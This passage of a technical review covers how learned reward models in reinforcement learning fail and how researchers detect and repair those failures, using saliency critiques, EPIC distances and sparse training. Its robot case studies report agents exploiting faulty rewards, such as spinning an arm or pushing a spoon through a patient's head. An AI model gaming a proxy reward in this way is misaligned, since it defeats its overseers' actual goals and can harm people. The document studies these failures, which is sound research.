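Shaping a reward with a potential function Φ changes the episode's return by only two terms, one for the starting state and one for the final state. The agent can't change its starting state, and the final term vanishes if Φ is zero at the end of the episode. Suppose Φ is 50 times the brightness of a lamp in the corner. The reward jumps by about 50 whenever the lamp comes on and falls by about 50 when it goes off. Every saliency map would show the lamp as the most important thing in the room, even though the best policy would not depend on it.

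So the maps raise false alarms, and they can also miss real faults. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security.

### From a suggestion to a test

A year earlier, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had criticized saliency maps more broadly in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of policies that play Atari games. They collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers and found that only three of the claims came with any further evidence.

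Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the maps of a trained agent light up at the tunnel. If they light up because the agent aims for tunnels, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. To check this, they shifted the bricks sideways in a version of the game whose internal state they could edit. The patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, so its brightness depended a lot on the tunnel's location.

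In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the display's brightness on the maps followed nearly the same pattern over time in every case. The maps correctly suggested that the score mattered but gave almost no information about how it affected the agent's play.

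Saliency maps can mislead partly because blurring a patch of the screen produces an image that the game could never display, and a network's output on such an image may mean very little. Editing the game's state and having the game render the result avoids this problem. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a saliency map as a source of hypotheses and testing each one with an intervention.

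The altered gridworld provides that intervention for a reward model. The map had shown only that the network used the second image, which fit other shortcuts equally well, and further study of the map could not have ruled them out. For instance, the network might have rewarded the agent for standing in either of the two corners, which would also have matched a skilled agent's recordings. With two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, the corner rule gives 1 and the visible-goal rule gives 0. The network's output was close to 0, which rules out the corner rule.

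The method works only if someone thinks of the right alteration. Feeding in an altered step shows what the reward model uses, but finding out whether that matters requires training an agent in the altered environment, as TwoGoals showed.

### Audits of current reward models

Saliency maps have gained little credibility since. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes their use on such agents as primarily exploratory. In *reward-lens* (2026), Nadaf found a similar gap inside two reward models for text, where the components that appeared to produce the score were mostly not the ones that changed it. The score of such a model is exactly the sum of the contributions from its internal components. Nadaf ranked the components by contribution and by how much the score changed when he swapped a component's activity between a preferred and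 a rejected answer. Over about 695 pairs per model, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

Researchers now more often test reward models by altering their inputs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the instruction while keeping the video of the robot fixed, and finds that the reward can flip from one extreme to the other.

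Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems that score robot videos against an instruction. They selected real recordings in which the usual cues of progress did not match actual progress, such as one of a robot making wiping motions while the stain remains. Elapsed time was the misleading cue for these systems, as the score was in Seaquest. In recordings with a setback or an unfinished ending, the scores from nearly two thirds of the systems mostly tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A popular quality check rewards this because it measures how well scores correlate with elapsed time on successful recordings. On that check, a control that ignored the video and output the elapsed time got a perfect 1.000, higher than all 27 systems.

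None of this shows which faults will affect a policy, which Michaud and colleagues left open. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *CriticHack*. They used a published reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the true completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

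The formula for the best policy under a penalty, with its factor of exp(reward / β), explains why. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing. If the reward model gives the first two 0.6 and the third 0.2, and β is 0.4, the new shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Both kinds of drawer-opening replace attempts that achieved nothing. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscore the attempts they replace.

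Luo and colleagues could apply this rule before training, because it needs only the original policy's attempts and their scores. In a block-stacking task, they predicted in which of three arrangements training with Robometer would go wrong. Stacks of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not increase in the other two. They also used the altered scene to correct the reward. Before scoring an attempt, they redrew its frames to return every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the true signal.

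Edited scenes can also be used to train reward models. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) considered a robot arm that should stay away from a laptop with a cup beside it. Dragging the arm aside moves it away from both objects, and none of the models they trained on such corrections learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. When they kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of their four models learned roughly the right rule. They generated all the corrections themselves, so it is still unknown how ordinary users would edit a scene.

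## Three robot tasks where accurate reward models produced bad behaviour

The agents that Michaud and colleagues trained on faulty rewards still earned a good part of the possible return, and the only outright failure they described was a thought experiment. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Tien and colleagues trained simulated robots that did fail outright. They describe the work as the first systematic study of the problem. In three tasks, a reward model predicted more than 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it still behaved badly.

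In Reacher, an arm with two joints should move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot should bring pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot should repeatedly scratch a given spot on a person's arm.

Tien and colleagues produced the recordings by training an expert policy on the true reward, then running it with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. A simulated teacher that made no mistakes compared every pair of recordings in a set. A set of 40 recordings gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 comparisons, 120 recordings give 7,140, and 324 give 52,326. The answers in the largest set are highly redundant because together they amount to one ranking of 324 recordings. Writing down that ranking takes about 2,240 bits, so each answer adds only 0.04 bits on average.

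These are the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Three runs is a small sample, but the gaps in Reacher and Itch Scratching are too wide for that to matter much. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10% while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, so the robot hit the target slightly more often but behaved much worse overall.

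### Ruling out a failure of policy training

A robot can fail because its reward is wrong, or because reinforcement learning did not find the behaviour that a good reward asks for. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had pointed out that training a policy and watching it cannot separate these two causes. Tien and colleagues separated them by training a second policy on the true reward and scoring both policies with both rewards:

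| Task | Reward used for scoring | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Reacher | true | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | learned | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Feeding | true | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | learned | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Itch Scratching | true | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the incompetent policy has a higher learned return than the competent one. Policy training is therefore not at fault, because an algorithm better at maximising learned return would still not have moved from the incompetent policy to the competent one.

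In the appendix's HalfCheetah task, by contrast, the reward model correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward above the policy trained on the learned reward. HalfCheetah is a simulated robot that should run forwards. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned return was 816 for the policy trained on the true reward and 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the latter policy's poor running to reinforcement learning. They think this task is easier for a reward model because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input. With only 780 comparisons, however, the reward model scored its own bad policy higher.

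The check shows that the reward model ranks a very bad policy above a very good one. It compares only two policies, so it doesn't show what the best possible policy under the learned reward would do. The term reward misidentification therefore applies only when the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, the trained policy does badly, and the learned reward scores that policy above a good one.

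### How each robot went wrong

Reacher's reward model received 13 numbers, eight of them irrelevant. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. It doesn't depend on joint speed, but speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. A gradient map of the learned reward showed a small positive gradient for the speed of one joint, and the robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but once the folded arm spun fast enough, the speed term outweighed everything else.

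In the feeding task, the learned reward used a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in the wrong way. Let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's, in metres, along a line from the face to the back of the head, so that d is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|d|, while the learned reward behaved like +d. Both are −0.2 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 20 cm behind, −|d| is still −0.2 and +d is +0.2. Every successful recording approached from the front, where the two formulas agree, so the robot learned that moving the spoon through the head and out the back was better than feeding the patient.

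In Itch Scratching, the reward model put too much weight on two components of the action, which correspond to two joints of the robot's arm. The robot kept the tool close to the itch and turned the last section of the arm in a circle. The learned reward encouraged this movement, whereas the true reward depends on the action only through a penalty for movement.

In two of the three tasks, the mistake involved a feature that belongs in the reward. A filter that removed every irrelevant feature and kept every causal one would not have corrected the wrong sign in Feeding.

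*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports a similar mistake in linear reward models, which have one weight per feature. The researchers gave these models a few hand-designed features, such as the distance to the mouth and the number of food pieces in it, and then added the robot's ordinary sensor readings. Success fell as they added more readings, although the useful features were still there. The models had put a large weight on force because successful recordings nearly always involved touching the person, while most failures dropped the food or swung the arm through empty air. One robot learned to press on the patient's head and body. Another pressed the scratching tool against its own base, which also registered as force.

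### Why the accuracy stayed high

Tien and colleagues found that even reward models with more than 99% test accuracy sometimes produced bad policies. A held-out comparison might pair an expert's recording with a nearly random one, and a model can rank those two correctly in many ways.

Luo and colleagues measured how this happens in their drawer task using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but when the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

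The overall figure is an average of the figures for each kind of failure, weighted by how common the failure is. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures. For the average to reach 0.850, the figure for the remaining 83% must be about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Most failures were attempts that achieved little, which the reward model recognised easily. These easy cases hid the failures that training would later make more common. This also happened on a physical arm, where training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%, with 120 trials per condition.

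### A distance between two rewards

Since accuracy is uninformative here, it would help to compare a learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rescaling and shaping change the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it takes three steps:

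1. Remove any shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) of each step with C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of steps, known as the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

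If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averaged terms in step 1 add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), and the two cancel. Scale has no effect either, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent method, which rescales both corrected rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them.

EPIC runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Rewards with no correlation at all are √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 apart.

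The result depends on which steps the coverage distribution includes. The two formulas from Feeding, −|d| and +d, show this. For rewards like these, which depend only on where the spoon ends up, step 1 just subtracts a constant.

| Spoon positions in the coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Only in front of the mouth | 1 | 0 |
| Evenly spread in front and behind | 0 | 0.707 |
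| Only behind the mouth | −1 | 1 |

With recordings from the front alone, EPIC would certify the faulty reward as perfect.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to exploit this weakness. A point moves through a maze towards a goal, and Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and 0.00005 on steps from an expert. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, with a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mix of expert and random behaviour, which included steps near the remote spot.

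They also proved that a small distance limits the damage. If R is the true reward and one trains perfectly on a learned reward instead, the return lost is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward and K is the factor by which one must multiply the coverage distribution so that it covers every step the two best policies take. If the policy trained on the learned reward makes movements that never occur in the data, no finite K is large enough and the bound says nothing. It is loose even with ideal coverage. For a reward that is always +1 or −1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 2 / (1 − γ). With K = 1, the bound exceeds that as soon as D reaches 1/8, and every distance that Tien and colleagues report is larger.

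### What optimisation did to the distance

Tien and colleagues computed EPIC on two sets of steps, those in the recordings used to train the reward model and those the robot took while training on the learned reward. They measured how far apart the two sets were by adding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions. For distributions p and q, the KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) under p.

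A small example gives a feeling for the units. Suppose a robot spins in 1% of the recorded steps and in 90% of its steps after training. The divergence is then

(0.90 − 0.01) · ln(0.90 / 0.01) + (0.99 − 0.10) · ln(0.99 / 0.10) ≈ 6.0

Real states have far too many combinations to count this way. Tien and colleagues therefore trained another network to tell the two sources apart, using 50 recordings from each, and calculated the ratio p/q from its output. If the network can separate the sources almost perfectly, the ratio can grow without limit, so the very large values are rough estimates.

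This table shows EPIC distances from the true reward, with the correlation that each distance implies in brackets:

| Reward model | On its training recordings | On steps from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network (hidden layers of 128 and 64 units) | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network (three hidden layers of 256 units) | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, teacher without errors | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
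| Feeding, teacher with errors | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, all causal features visible | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food pieces hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

The first two rows are the clearest example. On the recordings, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's. But it had no correlation with the true reward on the steps that policy training produced, because optimisation had taken the robot out of the region where the two rewards agree.

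### What made the failures better or worse

Tien and colleagues varied one part of the set-up at a time. They plot most effects on behaviour without printing the values, so the available numbers are mainly distances and divergences.

Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy in Reacher, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them also slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against these features. In Itch Scratching, the divergence between recordings and policy training fell from 18.7 to 8.6. In Feeding, the policy did not improve, and the divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the signed difference between spoon and mouth, a causal feature that remains after the irrelevant inputs are removed.

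Larger reward networks did not reliably improve the policies. With 780 comparisons, they made the policies worse. With 52,326, they helped steadily only in Feeding, and in Reacher the benefit disappeared at the largest size. Tien and colleagues compared the divergence of a smaller and a larger network four times. The larger network had the higher divergence three times, in one case 89 against 22. In the earlier version of the paper, larger networks also generally did worse, even though training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, a standard way to push useless weights towards zero.

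Some tests used an unreliable teacher whose answers were partly random. It got 2.7% of the 7,140 comparisons wrong (about 195) and 2.9% of the 52,326 (about 1,500). The policy was worse with the larger set, although the error rate was almost the same. Errors and distractors also seemed to compound each other. In Feeding, teacher errors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

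The EPIC distances for this test are weaker evidence. Tien and colleagues stress that the reward learned from the erring teacher was closer to the true reward than the one learned from the error-free teacher on the recordings, but further from it during policy training. However, all four correlations lie between 0.95 and 0.97, and the paper doesn't report the spread across its three runs. They also call the reward from the error-free teacher "properly learned", which seems doubtful given the 60% success rate in the main Feeding experiment.

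Hiding causal features had the largest effect. When the reward model in Feeding no longer received the number of food pieces as an input, it relied on the inputs it still had, including one joint angle and two components of the action. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth whether or not any food was left on it, and the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7. Unlike the other faults, EPIC can detect this one before any policy training. The correlation on the recordings was just 0.06, because a model without the necessary inputs can't imitate the true reward even there. However, an engineer can only use this check with access to the true reward, since EPIC compares it with the learned one.

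A reward model can fail even when it receives every input it needs. In Itch Scratching, a movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the skin near the target, has moved a minimum distance from its previous point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received the positions and forces for the current and previous steps, which were in principle enough to identify a valid scratch, but it didn't learn the rule. When Tien and colleagues added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether a valid scratch has just happened, performance improved drastically and the divergence fell from 15.6 to 8.6. They suspect that the model tends to rely on a few variables that correlate with reward throughout a recording, rather than learn a rule in which many variables matter only in combination. The gradients support this, since they stayed nearly constant over time where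 a correct rule would have made them change.

The repair works because a person did the hard part by programming a detector for valid scratches, which is most of a reward function.

### Would better recordings have prevented it?

All these recordings came from one expert, with random actions mixed in, and the researchers chose the full set before training began. Perhaps the results are due more to this narrow set of recordings than to learning from comparisons.

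The collection was reasonable by the standards of the field. Gleave and colleagues had found that mixing expert and random behaviour gave the best coverage in their maze, and the reward learned from comparisons worked there, with a return of −5.6 against −5.2 for the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tried recordings from different stages of an expert's training, but these did no better. In the earlier version of their paper, a person steered the robot by hand and deliberately produced eight successes, seven failures and five half-successes. The reward model learned more from these 20 recordings than from the same number of automatic ones, but the reward still got worse when its inputs included the robot's ordinary sensor readings.

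None of these collections contains the mistakes that a robot starts making after the recordings are collected. Asking the teacher for more comparisons while the robot learns, as Christiano and colleagues did, can include those mistakes. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings from the current policy, had the teacher compare them with each other and with the original recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The teacher could therefore rank spinning below reaching, but the policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low.

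It's hard to say why, because the appendix gives only plots. Each round trained the reward model for ten passes through the data and the policy for 100 iterations, and a different schedule might have done better. The recordings were also whatever the current policy produced, with no attempt to pick the most informative comparisons.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) suggests the opposite. It studied robots that search for good actions at every moment instead of training a policy. The planner starts from a policy that imitates the recordings, simulates 256 variations of that policy's next 20 steps, scores each with the reward model and executes a weighted average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the top scores. The planner uses the exact simulator, so neither a badly trained policy nor a wrong prediction of the robot's movements can explain a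 failure.

With 300 labels from a person, gentle search opened a drawer in 20 of 20 runs, while harder search never opened it. The imitating policy on its own had succeeded every time. Across the tasks, harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%, while accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Their planner stays close to the recorded behaviour, whereas the policies in Tien's experiments could do anything the robot's body allowed, which may explain why fresh labels helped in Bakshi and Bose's experiments but not in Tien's.

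Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the robot near its recordings. They reduced the learned reward by λ times the estimated divergence, with λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. This made the results worse. The estimate came from the network that distinguishes recordings from policy steps, which was trained beforehand and then frozen. The robot could now exploit this network as well as the reward model, by reaching states that the network misclassified as recordings. The result is evidence against using a frozen detector of unfamiliar states. It has little bearing on penalties that compare the policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy, because such penalties don't need a detector.

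### Why a small error on the data guarantees so little

Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the point that an agent optimised against a reward model with low prediction error can still lose a lot of return. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a version of this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, under assumptions that favour the learner. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the teacher's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With n comparisons, the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Yet in some problems, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however large n becomes.

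The two statements are compatible because the error measure in the first weights each direction of error by how much the compared behaviours varied in that direction. An error about something that hardly varied between those behaviours therefore adds almost nothing to the measured error.

A reward model with a tiny average error can still produce bad behaviour, even when there are only three behaviours to choose from. Let A be worth 1, and B and C be worth 0. The data contain any number of comparisons between A and B, but only one between A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fit scores C above A, because no other comparison includes C. The agent then chooses C and loses 1, so the expected loss is 0.27. Adding a million more comparisons between A and B would bring the average error on the data close to zero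 without reducing this loss.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that pessimism fixes the problem under an assumption about coverage. A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score, so C, with only one comparison behind it, receives a large deduction. The loss then shrinks along with the error. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that many learners reach the best policy even without pessimism when every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data. A robot arm with continuous joint angles is far from meeting that condition. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes the other extreme, in which the coefficient that measures coverage is infinite and the bound on the loss becomes vacuous.

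The result shows that bad problems exist, but not how common they are, and it assumes an agent that always takes the top-scoring action. Real reward models are neural networks with irrelevant inputs, so they don't meet the favourable assumptions either.

Bakshi and Bose worked out how a planner's restraint limits the error in its predicted gain. Suppose a planner starts with equal weights on N plans and shifts weight towards those with high scores. The true gain can differ from the predicted gain by at most σ · s, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the plans and s measures how unevenly the planner has distributed its weight. If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, s is √255, or about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the top plan typically beats the average by only about 2.8 standard deviations. A gain is therefore certain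 only if the standard deviation of the errors is nearly six times smaller than that of the scores, which requires a correlation of roughly 0.98 between learned and true returns on the planner's own candidates.

With gentler search, s is smaller and any positive correlation guarantees some gain. Bakshi and Bose used this to design a rule that sets the search strength from 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans. On two of the robot arm tasks, the robot using this rule earned 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return. This was the safest remedy they tested, but the robot would still have done slightly better without search.

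## Removing and regrowing connections to filter out noise

In Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the robot did much better once the researchers deleted the eight irrelevant inputs, which they could do because they already knew which inputs mattered. Dynamic sparse training, a way of training neural networks, may identify those inputs in the process. It leaves out most of the possible connections between neurons, and periodically removes some of the existing ones and adds new ones elsewhere.

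Each connection multiplies a number by a weight and passes it to the next neuron. In an ordinary (dense) layer, every input connects to every neuron, so 170 inputs and 256 neurons make 43,520 connections. At 80% sparsity, the same layer has 8,704 connections.

### Two ways to regrow a connection

Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, introduced a procedure called Sparse Evolutionary Training, or SET:

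1. Place a small number of connections at random.
2. Train their weights in the usual way for a while.
3. Remove the connections whose weights are closest to zero, for example 30% of them.
4. Add the same number of connections in random empty places and return to step 2.

Each update removes weights near zero, which barely changes the output. Mocanu and colleagues mainly wanted smaller networks. On a standard set of small photographs, their SET network classified 74.84% correctly with about 0.3 million weights, while a carefully tuned dense network from earlier work reached 74.1% with 31 million. A sparse network with fixed connections did worse than SET.

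They also noticed that in networks trained on images of handwritten digits, connections moved towards the pixels in the centre, where the digits appear, leaving the pixels at the edges with few or none.

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, which removes connections in the same way but uses the gradient of the loss, rather than chance, to place new ones. The gradient at an empty place measures how fast the loss would change if a weight there moved away from zero, and RigL grows connections where it is largest. This requires computing gradients for the whole dense layer, but only at the updates, which were 100 training steps apart in most of the experiments. In a large image classifier at 90% sparsity, accuracy was 65.8% with fixed connections, 69.6% with SET and 72.0% with RigL, compared with 76.8% for the dense network.

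### One update by hand

Suppose a layer has one neuron and six inputs. R1 and R2 are relevant, and N1 to N4 are noise. All six vary independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron should output 1.0 × R1 + 0.8 × R2, and training minimises half the squared error. The layer has three connections, currently to R1, N1 and N2.

The gradient for a weight is the error (output minus target) times the input. Because the inputs are independent, the gradient averaged over many examples is the current weight minus the correct weight. A missing connection counts as a weight of 0.

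| Input | Correct weight | Weight before the update | Average gradient once N1 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| R2 | 0.8 | none | −0.80 |
| N1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| N2 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| N3 | 0 | none | 0 |
| N4 | 0 | none | 0 |

The update removes the connection to N1, which has the smallest weight, leaving R2, N1, N3 and N4 without connections. RigL chooses R2. In a batch of 100 examples, the gradients for the three noise inputs would typically be about 0.08 instead of 0, which is still only a tenth of the gradient for R2. SET has a one in four chance of choosing R2, so it needs four updates on average.

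The new connection starts with a weight of 0. Suppose each training step moves every weight 1% of the way to its correct value. After 100 steps, the weights are 0.96 on R1, 0.51 on R2 and −0.04 on N2, so the next update removes the connection to N2. Both relevant inputs now have a connection, and the third connection has to go to a noise input because the layer always keeps three.

After only five steps, R2 would have a weight of 0.04 and N2 a weight of −0.11, so an update at that point would remove the useful connection. R2's weight needs 14 steps to exceed N2's in magnitude.

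### When connections gather on the wrong inputs

Over repeated updates, the weight on a relevant input grows because its gradients keep pointing the same way until the weight is large. The gradients for an independent noise input point up on some examples and down on others, so its weight stays small and the connection is soon removed.

The handwritten digits are an easier case than noise. Evci and Castro (2020) explain in *Improving Sparse Training with RigL* that connections from the edge pixels have no meaningful gradients. A pixel that is always black has the value 0, so its gradient, the error times that value, is also 0. A random number produces a gradient on every example, and this gradient becomes small only when averaged across examples.

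The averaging requires fresh data, which an agent collects throughout its training. A reward model, however, may train repeatedly on the same 100 comparisons, in which some noise features match the teacher's choices by chance. RigL adds the missing connections with the largest gradients, so it may well add a connection to one of these features.

An important input can also have a small weight. If R1 changed from metres to centimetres, its values would be 100 times larger and its correct weight would be 0.01. The removal step would then delete the most useful connection in the layer. RigL would probably restore it at the next update, because the gradient would also be 100 times larger, but SET might take longer.

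With correlated distractors, the method can make the reward model less accurate. In the red and blue box example, a lead of 1 in size and 2 in redness produced weights of 0.8 on size and 1.6 on colour. Removing the smaller weight deletes size, the causal feature. Further training can then restore the lead of 4 in reward by raising the weight on colour to 2. When the colours swap, the model gives the large blue box a 2% chance of being preferred, down from 8% before the removal. RigL wouldn't help if both connections were missing, since the gradient for colour is twice the gradient for size.

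### Agents in extremely noisy environments

*Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023) applied SET to agents whose inputs were mostly noise. These agents received the true reward, so the study is about policies, not reward models.

Grooten and colleagues devised the extremely noisy environment, the padded kind of task that Muslimani and colleagues later used for Cheetah-run. If the original state has d features and noise is to make up a fraction n of the padded state, the new length is

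d / (1 − n), rounded up if necessary

HalfCheetah has 17 original features, and the total rises to 170 when 90% of the features are noise and to 1,700 when 99% are. For Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, the total rises from 376 to 3,760 and 37,600. The agent isn't told which features are real.

A dense network has trouble filtering out noise features because many small disturbances add up. Suppose that in HalfCheetah at 90% noise, every weight into a neuron is 0.05 and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The 17 real features together move the neuron's input by about 0.05 × √17 ≈ 0.2, and the 153 noise features move it by about 0.05 × √153 ≈ 0.6. At 99% noise, the disturbance is about ten times as large as the signal. Training has to shrink each noise weight, and at 90% noise the first layer has 153 × 256 = 39,168 of them. Grooten and colleagues hypothesise that a sparse layer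 can improve faster by moving its connections than a dense layer can by adjusting all its weights.

They tested this with Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), which they added to SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3. Both algorithms train an actor, the network that chooses actions, and two critics, which estimate the return that follows an action. ANF makes only the input layer of each network sparse, because that is where noise and real features enter separately. Evci and colleagues had instead kept the first layer dense in some of their image classifiers, because making it sparse harmed performance disproportionately and saved little.

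ANF's input layers are 80% sparse. Every 1,000 steps, ANF removes the 5% of connections with the smallest weights and regrows the same number at random. Grooten and colleagues used this method, called SET, because an earlier comparison had found that it worked about as well as RigL in reinforcement learning. They also erased the optimiser's record of past gradients for each removed connection, so that a connection regrown later would start afresh.

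These are the returns of TD3 agents at 90% noise after a million training steps, with five runs per setting. Walker2d is a two-legged robot, and Hopper has one leg.

| Task | Dense TD3 | TD3 with ANF |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 2,942 | 3,330 |

ANF's advantage over dense networks is by far the largest in Humanoid, where the agent has to ignore 3,384 noise features. Even without noise, dense SAC scored only about 4,500 in that task. In the three smaller tasks, dense networks performed fairly well at 90% noise but fell well behind ANF at 95% and above. In Humanoid, ANF also had trouble at those higher levels.

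Each input of the HalfCheetah agents started with about 51 connections. During training, the average rose for real features and fell for noise features, as intended. Some of the 17 real features also ended up with fewer than 51, presumably because the robot could run without them.

At 80% sparsity, this filtering necessarily leaves many connections to noise. The 17 real features can have at most 17 × 256 = 4,352 connections in a layer. At 90% noise, the layer has 8,704 connections, so at least half must lead to noise. At 99%, it has 87,040, and at least 95% must. Yet SAC with ANF averaged a return of 10,007 in HalfCheetah at 99% noise, compared with 11,914 at 90%. Much of the filtering must therefore come from small weights on the noise connections. Grooten and colleagues also tried setting the sparsity equal to the noise fraction, which leaves exactly as many connections as the real features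 can use. This gave higher returns at 95% and 98% noise and lower returns at 90% and 99%.

ANF's advantage could come from having fewer weights rather than from moving them. To check, Grooten and colleagues trained a version with fixed sparse connections on Humanoid. It did better than the dense network but clearly worse than ANF, so both explanations are partly right.

### Louder, imitated and shifting noise

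Grooten and colleagues made the noise harder to ignore in several ways. When they raised its standard deviation from 1 to 16 in HalfCheetah, SAC with ANF still did almost as well as dense SAC had done with the original noise.

To make the noise look more like real features, they also recorded how often each real feature took each value in a trained agent's behaviour, then drew the noise from those frequencies. Both kinds of agent did considerably worse, though ANF kept a large lead. The imitation is limited, because an imitated joint angle jumps to an unrelated value at every step, whereas a real one changes gradually. The noise features also remain independent distractors, since nothing ties them to the reward.

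To simulate a change in which information is relevant, they shuffled all the inputs every million steps without giving the agent any signal. Returns collapsed after each shuffle, but the agents with ANF recovered faster than the dense ones. The connections that ANF had left on noise inputs helped, because some of those inputs now carried real features.

A reviewer pointed out that noise centred on zero makes the task easier for ANF. Grooten and colleagues then shifted the mean, using SAC on HalfCheetah at 98% noise:

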